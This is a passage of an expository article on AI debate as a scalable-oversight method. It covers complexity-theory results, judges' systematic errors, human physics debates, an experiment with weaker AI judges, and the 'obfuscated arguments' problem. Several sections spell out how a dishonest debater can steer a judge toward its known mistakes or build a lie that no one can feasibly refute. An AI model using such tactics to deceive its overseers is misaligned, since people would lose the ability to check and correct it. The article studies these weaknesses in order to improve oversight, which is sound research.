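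The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that this method covers exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the program consult a polynomial-sized table prepared in advance for questions of a given length.

A judge can't manage with many fewer bits. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so 20 bits can lead it to at most about a million places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach every one of those bits, so it must read at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps, because even a judge that may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log(n) − 3 bits for such a question, where n is the question's length.

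Feigenbaum reported a result from the 1990s in which a coin-tossing referee reads only a constant number of bits, however long the debate. This looks stronger than the result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because it counts only bits of the transcript, while they also count what the judge reads of the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a question of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20, however complex the problem. That figure is too low, because "logarithmic" allows for a constant multiple. If the judge's calculation needs a circuit of n³ gates, their formula gives about 63 bits for a question of that length. This is still tiny, and it may be very hard to prove that any particular problem requires many more bits than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log(n) + 6 bits would also show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, while the best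 lower bound they cite for a problem of this kind is about 5n.

Only the judge saves work. Alice has to write out a million or a trillion bits, and Bob has to search them for a mistake, so that the judge can read a few dozen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would need as little reading as the theory allows.

### Why random processes break the simple protocol

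If the false half always contains a false step, Bob can find it by repeatedly splitting the dispute. This works, for example, for a simulation of the solar system in which the laws of motion determine each state from the one before. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this method fails when chance plays a part.

Suppose waves push a drifting boat one metre east or one metre west every minute, with equal probability. After 1,000 minutes the boat will probably be within a few dozen metres of where it started. The judge asks for a typical final position, and Alice claims 1,000 metres east. When asked where the boat was after 500 minutes, she says 500 metres east. Whichever half Bob challenges, she continues in the same way, until they are discussing a single minute in which the boat moved one metre east. The judge sees nothing wrong with that, because it happens half the time.

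The probability of the whole journey is 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. Yet Bob can't point to a false step, because ordinary steps can add up to an absurd outcome. Alice has chosen the lucky outcome at every step, but the judge sees only one of those steps.

One remedy is to include the coin tosses in the question, as a list of which way the waves push in each minute. The process is then no longer random, and Alice makes a detectable mistake as soon as she contradicts the list. The theorem applies again, but the debaters must now work out the exact consequences of that list. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference early on leads to large differences later, and Irving and colleagues thought that no practical AI was likely to learn to calculate them exactly.

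Bob could instead look for a measurement that reveals the trick. In Alice's story the boat moved east 1,000 times out of 1,000, when the expected number is 500, give or take about 16. That count would persuade any judge who knows some statistics. But a cleverer liar would choose a less conspicuous run of luck, and Irving and colleagues did not believe that a revealing measurement always exists.

Bob might also describe another journey whose steps are just as plausible but that ends somewhere else. If the two journeys point to different decisions, the judge learns not to rely on either. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest Alice who had offered a typical example. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open the problem of finding a natural debate about random processes.

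### Unlimited debaters and a flawless judge

No physical machine could play these debates perfectly in every case. Lechner and colleagues appeal to the widely held principle in computer science that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any device that can exist. If that is right, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE.

They suggest that when an AI seems to solve such problems, it has learned regularities in the cases that actually arise. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. On this view, AI systems may surpass people mainly by knowing things about the world that people don't, whereas the theorem assumes the debaters have greater computing power.

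Irving and colleagues similarly did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that a weak supervisor need not be the bottleneck, since in principle only the strength of the debaters and the quality of their training limit what debate can achieve. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still considered it unclear whether debate works for debaters with limited computing power.

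In the theorem, one can also choose a suitable judge program for each problem, so the judge always gets the last step right. Developers who rely on people are limited to the judges they can find. If the judge in the prime-counting debate had believed that 15 is prime, Alice would have won with her seven primes, even though Bob challenged the right half every time.

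## What the judge must be able to check in a single step

Debate replaces a large judgement, such as how many primes a range contains, with a small one, such as whether a single number is prime. If the judge gets the small one wrong, nothing else in the debate corrects the mistake. The guarantee therefore depends on single-step verifiability, the assumption that the judge will correctly decide the one small step the debate narrows to. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues built this dependence into their rules for debates between people at OpenAI. The judge's opinion of the final round settles the whole debate, and the earlier rounds are only context.

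### One wrong belief is enough

Suppose a judge can correctly say whether each number from 1 to 100 is prime, except that it thinks 91 is prime, perhaps because 91 doesn't appear in the usual times tables (it equals 7 × 13). If someone drew the final question at random from these numbers, the judge would get it wrong 1% of the time, and a liar would win 1% of debates.

But the debaters choose the final question. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, counting 91 as one of them. She says there are 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 above 50, where there are really ten. At each later split, she puts the extra prime in the part that contains 91. Bob loses if he challenges a true count, and he also loses if he follows the false counts down to 91, because the judge mistakes 91 for a prime.

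If Alice is honest and claims 25, Bob can keep challenging the part that contains 91 until she has to say that 91 is not prime. The judge wrongly thinks it is, so Bob wins. One mistake in a hundred is therefore enough for a false answer to always beat the true one.

A debater has to know about the mistake to exploit it. If Alice steers the debate to 91 in 30% of debates and otherwise ends on a random number, she wins 30.7% of the time. Training can raise her win rate, because each win reinforces the choices that led to it.

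Mistakes that judges make at random are much less dangerous than mistakes they share, because a majority vote can correct most random ones. If each of 11 judges has an independent 20% chance of getting a question wrong, their majority vote is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested votes of this kind. But if all 11 judges believe that 91 is prime, voting won't correct the error.

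The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits shows how a liar can steer the judge toward particular mistakes. When the judge saw six random pixels, its mistakes were spread somewhat randomly across pairs of digits. When a liar chose three of the six, most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this probably came from a rule that let debaters reveal only the white pixels that make up the digit. Under that rule, an honest debater couldn't refute a false 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

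### Allowing for some mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that both the institute's safety case and Anthropic's research agenda describe systematic human error as a weak point of debate. It proposes a protocol for judges who are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones.

Alice defends a statement, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. In the prime-counting example, with ε at 1%, he can overrule the judge on one number. He uses this on 91, and Alice's claim of 26 primes fails. Her correct claim of exactly 25 would also fail, because he could declare that 97 is not prime. She could still defend the claim that there are at least 20. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still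 holds under any small set of wrong answers.

A commenter suggested that this could rule out far too much. Suppose the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops, and ε is a fraction of all possible programs. Bob could then overrule every answer about that program, because those answers are a tiny part of the total. One reply was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The safety margin would then be set by what still allows useful work, which may not be what safety requires.

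The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People might correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally meet, yet trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to the 1% they get wrong. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters end on, but they would still need evidence beyond a good record on ordinary questions that people answer those questions correctly.

### Where a small step goes wrong

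Belief bias can lead a judge to reject a correct step. Irving and colleagues collected psychological findings that suggest ways to reduce it. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to the bias, so developers could give more weight to judges who are less prone. Asking people to answer from what is known, rather than what they believe, can raise their scores on science tests. Two studies found that time pressure affects the bias, and another found that it does not. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the bias, which helps the honest side only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

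A judge may also lack the concepts a step uses. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They eventually discuss "functors", mappings studied in category theory. Both agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. But Alice denies that there is only one such free functor.

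Someone who has never heard of functors can still see that Alice is wrong. If Kim is the eldest child of the mayor, the town has only one mayor, and nobody has two eldest children, then only one person can be Kim. The reasoning about functors has the same form. Alice can't avoid this conclusion by rejecting a statement she had already accepted, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

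This works only if each word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. Mathematicians who call a functor "unique" often mean that any two candidates have the same structure, even if they are not identical. An argument that used the strict sense in one line and the loose sense in another could look valid to an outsider and still contain a gap. Irving and colleagues expected their example to leave readers uneasy, partly because a debater might hide a flaw of this sort.

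Much expert knowledge is harder to reduce to such steps. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano argued that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. For example, a doctor might recognise a rare illness after seeing thousands of patients. The doctor's confidence is reasonable, but it rests on that experience rather than on a few premises that a judge could inspect.

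Ambiguous wording causes trouble even when the subject is familiar. Barnes and colleagues used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In their early, unstructured debates, even very smart and motivated judges were not reliable after about an hour.

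When Barnes and colleagues made the debaters focus on one claim at a time, the dishonest side exploited ambiguous language. It is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters. In the ice puzzle, for example, "the ice" could mean the frozen water or the whole cube including its bubble. A debater could use one meaning to discuss how the cube floats and the other to discuss how much water it leaves behind. Cross-examination makes it harder to switch meanings in this way.

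Dishonest debaters also made claims that were individually true but broke the problem down in a misleading way. An honest debater who could challenge only one claim had no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer its claims supported. The honest debater could then dispute the overall impression, although the judge had to understand why it was misleading.

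### Probabilities, evidence and values

Some final steps depend on differences too small for most people to judge. In one honest argument about a physics puzzle, Barnes and Christiano found that the two sides' probabilities for a final claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. These small differences matter in a long argument. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims to be true, it is 74% likely when each claim is 99% likely, but only 29% likely when each is 96% likely.

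A debater who gives honest probabilities can also lose under a simple win-or-lose rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with one that penalises overconfidence by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the liar scores 0.02 points more than the honest debater 98% of the time but 5.3 points less the other 2%, so the honest debater is ahead by about 0.09 points on average. Applying this rule still requires someone to find out whether the claim was true.

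Other questions require a judge to weigh many pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They also wanted debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other side had overstated it. This approach works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the primes do, but they were not sure it works in general.

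Suppose a burglary case has five clues, each three times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. Before the clues, the odds of guilt are 1 to 100. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 243, and guilt becomes about 71% likely. If two of them both depend on whether one witness is right, and so count as one clue, the odds rise only 81-fold, and guilt is about 45% likely. A judge could assess every clue correctly and still reach the wrong verdict by treating all five as independent. The debaters could make independence the final question, but the judge would then need to understand why it matters.

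It may be unclear what would count as a mistake by the judge on a moral question. Irving and colleagues thought someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but not for complex moral questions. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias changes when a debate grows from one step to two or three. Buhl and colleagues avoid the issue by limiting their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. However, one of their examples asks for an "appropriate" way for a software agent to store context, which still leaves the judge some discretion.

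### Judges who see only part of the debate

A debate may be too long for the judge to follow even if every step is easy. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this is enough, just as a beginner can judge a game of Go without following the strategy. The PSPACE theorem also holds for such judges, as long as the individual statements are not too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a judge that sees even less, since it checks a single gate.

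People may be less reliable than programs at this kind of work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step cannot notice, for instance, that "the ice" meant something different three statements earlier.

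Zhang and colleagues worked out when a person who makes mistakes should prefer several small checks to one large one. In their model, one AI defends a claim with no opponent, and the person chooses what to check. Suppose an organiser must confirm that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the schedule violates one. A random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, so the organiser needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it. But if the organiser misreads 1% of checks and rejects the schedule at the first apparent failure, even a perfect schedule has only about a 5% chance of passing all 299.

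An opponent who knows where the conflict is can reduce the judge's work to a single check. Without such an opponent, several small checks are better than one large one only if they are easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a mistake. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Under assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks met the reliability targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not.

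### Concepts that may not break down

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, doubted that every concept breaks down into steps a judge can check. In 2022, he imagined a time traveller trying to convince someone from 1800 that "Today I played Fortnite" is true, while an equally knowledgeable opponent argued against it. The traveller would first have to establish that electricity, computers, video games and the internet exist. Hobbhahn suspected that some ideas, such as string theory, might be too hard for certain judges even when carefully broken down.

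Rohin Shah replied that the judge would not have to understand electricity. The full justification might contain 2^1000 statements, but a debate would follow only one path through them. That path could end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair push each other slightly apart, which a person from 1800 could test. The opponent's failure to find a weaker point would count in favour of the rest of the justification.

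Hobbhahn asked whether the same method could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah agreed that dogs could not judge debates, because their present abilities fall below the threshold a judge must reach for the method to work. If people also fall below it for some of what AI systems know, debate would fail there too. But Shah found it hard to believe that a person with a billion years to examine every step of an AI's reasoning would never understand a concept.

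Another of Hobbhahn's examples was a world where accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. A liar can argue from what the judge already believes, while the honest debater has to overturn those beliefs. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward the liar. Hobbhahn came to think that in a longer debate the honest side could point out one inconsistency at a time, without first explaining the correct theory. He revised his essay, withdrew most of his objections, and concluded that the remaining question was whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

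Shah's answer reduces what the judge needs to understand but requires more of the debaters. If each statement rests on two others, a tree with 2^1000 statements at the bottom has 1,000 levels, and the opponent must choose the right branch at every one. He also assumes that people are above the threshold.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving offer a reason to expect that human-sized steps exist. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely believe that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, there should be a human-checkable version of the AI's reasoning that is only polynomially longer. That version could still be far too long to write out. If the AI takes a million steps and the human-checkable version takes the cube of that number, it would be 10^18 steps long.

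### Human judgement as a black box

Nobody can write a formula for a person's judgement, so theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step without showing how it got the answer.

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. She writes out every step, predicting what a human expert would say whenever the instructions call for judgement. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question, however many studies the review covers.

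In 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall, a colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that a proof about supervising AI is relevant to human judges only if it still holds when everyone can consult a black box. Complexity theorists say that such a result relativises. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises because Alice and Bob still take turns making "there is" and "for all" moves, and their reasoning doesn't change if the judge consults a black box before giving the verdict.

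The theorem that one unlimited player can prove everything in PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when the computation is allowed to query a black box, such as a person's judgement. The algebra in its proof uses values other than 0 and 1, and a person can say whether a study is flawed (1) or sound (0) but cannot judge a study whose flaw has the value 5. A different proof would not solve this in general, because with a randomly chosen black box, one player almost certainly cannot prove everything in PSPACE.

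This is a strong reason to have two competing debaters. However, Irving and Marshall presented their requirement as a rule of thumb and did not think meeting it was enough to make a method safe. Representing human intuition as a single black box leaves out the limits of what the AI systems know.

*How to Avoid Debate* describes cases in which one AI can efficiently prove its answers even with a black box. In one such case, the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the box's answers were wrong. The same tolerance for mistakes lets Alice win when Bob can overrule the judge, so debate may be unnecessary for the questions on which it works best despite a judge's mistakes.

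The black-box model does not show that people can judge the final step because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its proofs define a person's answers as correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving allow those answers to vary at random. Alice then states the probability of each answer, and the judge can test a disputed probability by asking the same question many times. Repetition averages out random variation, but it does not correct a consistent mistake, such as a person's belief that 91 is prime.

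### Whether judges check what a critic says

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined how AI judges respond when an opponent gives them something to check. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed, and both then argued for their positions. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it believed to be false. For comparison, they ran a version without the critic, a form of consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own solution.

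The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had worked through the problem on its own.

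| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own check, without critic | Judge did its own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
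| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, but the results for the other two were statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge's score without a critic rose.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must recognise correct solutions better than the judge can from the problem and solution alone. The judge must also treat the critic's statements as claims to check rather than testimony to summarise.

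The critics in the two unsuccessful pairs had almost no advantage over their judges. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough for a pair to succeed, because this was true of the models in all five pairs. They solved 60–74% of problems on their own and scored 76–91% when they checked solutions.

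In the successful pairs, the critic often gave the judge something small and concrete to check, such as an input for which a program produces the wrong output or an example grid that contradicts a puzzle's proposed rule. The judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct solutions stayed roughly the same. We would expect this result from single-step verifiability, since the judge needs to examine only one input to see that a program fails.

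These judges also scored within three points of their critics. A judge that copied its critic would do the same, so the scores alone do not show that checking mattered. The transcript reviews suggest that the judges did more than copy, but the reviews for the programming problems covered only about 20 transcripts for each kind of right or wrong verdict.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In the complexity proofs, long exchanges narrow a dispute to a step the judge can check, but a failing input has already narrowed it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about arguments that need many rounds to reach that step.

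The two conditions are also hard to separate with only five pairs, because both held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two. The successful pairs contained the more capable models, and even a careful judge would have gained little from a critic no better than itself. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to tasks such as designing scientific experiments, where a flaw may be a hidden assumption that no one can test by running a program.

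The critics were not trained with a reward for winning debates. When they were wrong, they mostly approved bad solutions and seldom invented objections to good ones, so believing their objections seldom misled a judge. A critic trained to win could learn to invent objections. The gpt-oss judge would have trouble noticing, because it did its own check in only 31% of the correct verdicts reviewed.

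## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

Even a judge who evaluates every small step correctly depends on the opponent to point out the flawed one. In the programming tasks, a critic who suspected a bug could look for an input that made the program fail. Many other false arguments can't be tested this way. In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

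### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues ran debates about physics puzzles with people standing in for AI systems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. If laypeople can't reward physicists for correct answers, they will probably also struggle to do so for a machine that knows more physics than anyone.

The team wanted puzzles that confused attentive judges, had one right answer and took several lines of reasoning to solve. The debaters also had to understand the answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for how the spring behaved, even though videos showed the behavior clearly.

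Workers hired online as judges often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano screened them. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but would still find the puzzles hard.

The team ran debates, looked for the tactic that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to block it and tried again. In the early free-form debates, the dishonest side often won by evasion. For example, one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The opponent avoided answering by asking what the question meant and adding another question.

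Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater made two to four claims and then objected to the other's claims, and the next round was about one disputed objection. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection.

Later rules sometimes let a randomly selected debater choose the next topic. A dishonest debater could then keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a claim the judge understood. Barnes and Christiano responded by deducting a few points from a debater for each topic they chose.

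The rules for how debaters gave probabilities for linked claims also changed. Suppose an honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would seem to concede a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rule, the debater could give the first claim a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance if the first is true.

These changes, together with cross-examination, dealt with many dishonest tactics, but they didn't help an honest debater who didn't know which claim to attack. An early case came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But by Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply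 that one pipe had a higher pressure and a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but the rules settle a debate on one small claim, and the honest debater didn't know which claim to choose.

### A lie that takes ten short moves

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the argument contains at least one faulty step, but neither can feasibly find it. This reverses the central claim of debate, because the lie is easy to build but infeasible to refute.

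To build one, a liar needs statements whose truth neither debater knows. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false answer, F. She picks a statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true because its condition isn't met. Bob knows that F is false, but he doesn't know whether A is true, so he has to guess which claim to challenge.

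Alice then splits the challenged claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. If Bob guessed wrong, she is now defending a truth and no longer has to say anything false. After ten rounds, the debate could have ended at any of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Alice has written ten pairs of claims, and Bob's chance of catching her was one in 1,024. Questioning saved copies of Alice doesn't help him, because they don't know where the error is either.

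In a real debate, Alice's statements must also sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano believed this was possible for all the physics questions they studied. They wrote examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early forks in these arguments, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking over every claim.

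The prime-counting debate depended on Bob being able to count the primes in each half. Barnes and colleagues considered a counting problem in which both debaters know the total for the whole range but can count exactly only within short ranges and have to estimate the rest. Suppose Alice adds eight to the true total. At each split, she spreads the surplus over both halves so neither count looks far from the estimate. After ten splits, roughly eight of the 1,024 short ranges have a wrong count. Bob has to guess at every split, so he reaches one of the wrong counts in only about 0.8% of debates.

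### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on such numbers being hard to factor. According to the online tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026), nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048, which has 2,048 binary digits, as of 1 December 2026, and the record was a number with 896.

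On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring large numbers becomes easy, the example will need a different hard problem, but its logic will be the same.

A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For any prime p above 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. Bob uses a test of this kind to argue that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and adds a proof that the test never rejects a prime.

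Alice says that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. She therefore picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

1. No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
2. No prime between X and the square root divides it.

Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find the factor after about 1,024 answers, so he would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to be sure of winning.

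(In Barnes and Christiano's version, the second claim covers every number above X. Bob would then know where to start, because the larger factor is always above the square root and the smaller one below it. But he would soon be stuck at a later split.)

Alice can then make the same complaint about Bob's proof, which also has two parts, a lemma and the claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. She says one of them must be wrong, but she can't tell which.

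### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for its conclusion to follow. One step is false, nobody knows which, and the judge has time to check ten. If the judge picks ten at random, they have a 1% chance of including the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps and a critic who insists there is a mistake somewhere.

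The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were lying. A judge who began by thinking there was a 50% chance of a flaw should lower that estimate only to 49.7% after the ten checks. If the judge sides with the argument, nearly every obfuscated argument wins. If the judge sides with the critic, anyone can defeat a long, sound argument by claiming that it must contain an error.

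Scoring debaters on their probabilities helps, but only slightly. Suppose the debate ends on a random step, Bob honestly gives that step a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, Bob outscores Alice by about 0.0014 points per debate on average, an advantage that would take roughly 11,000 debates to reach two standard errors. If the judge also wrongly rejected one true step in 1,000, a sound argument would get the same score as the flawed one.

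The honest debater therefore still has an advantage, but it may be too small to use. Barnes and Christiano called this a possible "important quantitative limitation" of debate. They also noted that a judge who could check enough steps to tell the two cases apart would have little need for a complicated debate. Each side could write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

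Choosing the ten steps more cleverly doesn't help if the only way to learn what a person would say about a step is to ask them. Li and colleagues proved this for a judge who has an honest opponent's help and can choose each check based on earlier answers. For any sound argument of 1,000 steps, a judge making m checks will accept some flawed version almost as often. The gap in acceptance rates is at most m/1,000, or one percentage point for ten checks.

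If a judge can make only ten checks across 1,000 steps, at least one step has no more than a 1% chance of being checked, however the judge spreads the checks, and that step could be the false one. The proof doesn't cover an opponent that can partly predict a person's answers without asking, and such an opponent might have a good idea of where to look for the false step.

### Showing that a mistake would have turned up

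Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 would be a real problem for debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof is much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while Bob's failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence that the number has none. Judges could learn to reject arguments like Alice's. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of Bob's proof. That possibility also makes the example easier than the general problem.

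An honest debater could try the same reply elsewhere, by showing that a critic would find any error in an argument like its own. Suppose the judge initially puts the chance of an error at 50% and believes that the critic would find 90% of such errors. If the critic finds none, the chance falls to about 9%.

But the honest debater must be able to justify that 90%. When another reader suggested debating whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated, Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but a layperson cannot check that feeling. Even experts can be wrong about whether someone would have noticed an error, and Barnes and Christiano pointed out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

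Barnes and Christiano also considered whether judges could recognise obfuscated arguments by their form, but honest arguments can have the same features. Like obfuscated arguments, they can be long, be ruined by a single error, and differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and intuitions, and then have to replace each one with many small steps that a layperson can follow. When they wrote out honest arguments for two of their puzzles, one had about 30 claims and was less than half complete. The other had more than 20, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge.

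### What debaters with limited time can establish

With unlimited computing power, debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, or in NEXP if the rules allow cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited power, but hoped that AI systems would have clever ways of representing huge arguments and could unpack the small part a judge needed to see. After the physics debates, they considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

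MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may choose at random what to check, as long as his chance of a wrong verdict stays small. Merlin cannot add anything later, so the proof must contain his whole case.

In the parcel company example, Alice can write down a timetable for Arthur to check, but if she claims that it still works whichever ten roads close, she can't list every case. Arthur can accept her claim only if she has a shorter reason. For instance, every delivery might have eleven fast enough routes that share no roads, so that ten closures always leave one open. Without such a reason, the debate wouldn't establish the claim, even if it were true and Alice were justified in believing it.

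One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote any unsupported sentence from the other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But debaters with polynomial time can only write arguments of polynomial length, so the method can't handle problems outside the complexity class MA.

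That still allows arguments too long for an unaided person to understand, provided they are small compared with the computing power used in training. Longer arguments can also be trustworthy if it would take many errors to make their conclusions wrong, because random checks would probably find one of those errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument. They thought researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably locate flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each conclusion.

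### How often AI debaters would do this

The human debates show that obfuscation is possible, but not how common it would be. The dishonest debaters were helping to look for weaknesses in the rules, and Barnes and Christiano gave no figure for how often the tactic succeeded. They hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the errors. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a liar could be evasive instead. But Barnes suggested that people may not be naturally good at a strategy that AI models could master.

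*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites the same human debates as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to use obfuscation, and proposes new rules to prevent it. The incentive it describes is real, since a tactic that usually beats an honest opponent earns a high reward. But a model in training must first stumble on the tactic and then win with it often enough for training to reinforce it, whereas the human debaters could work it out by thinking about the rules.

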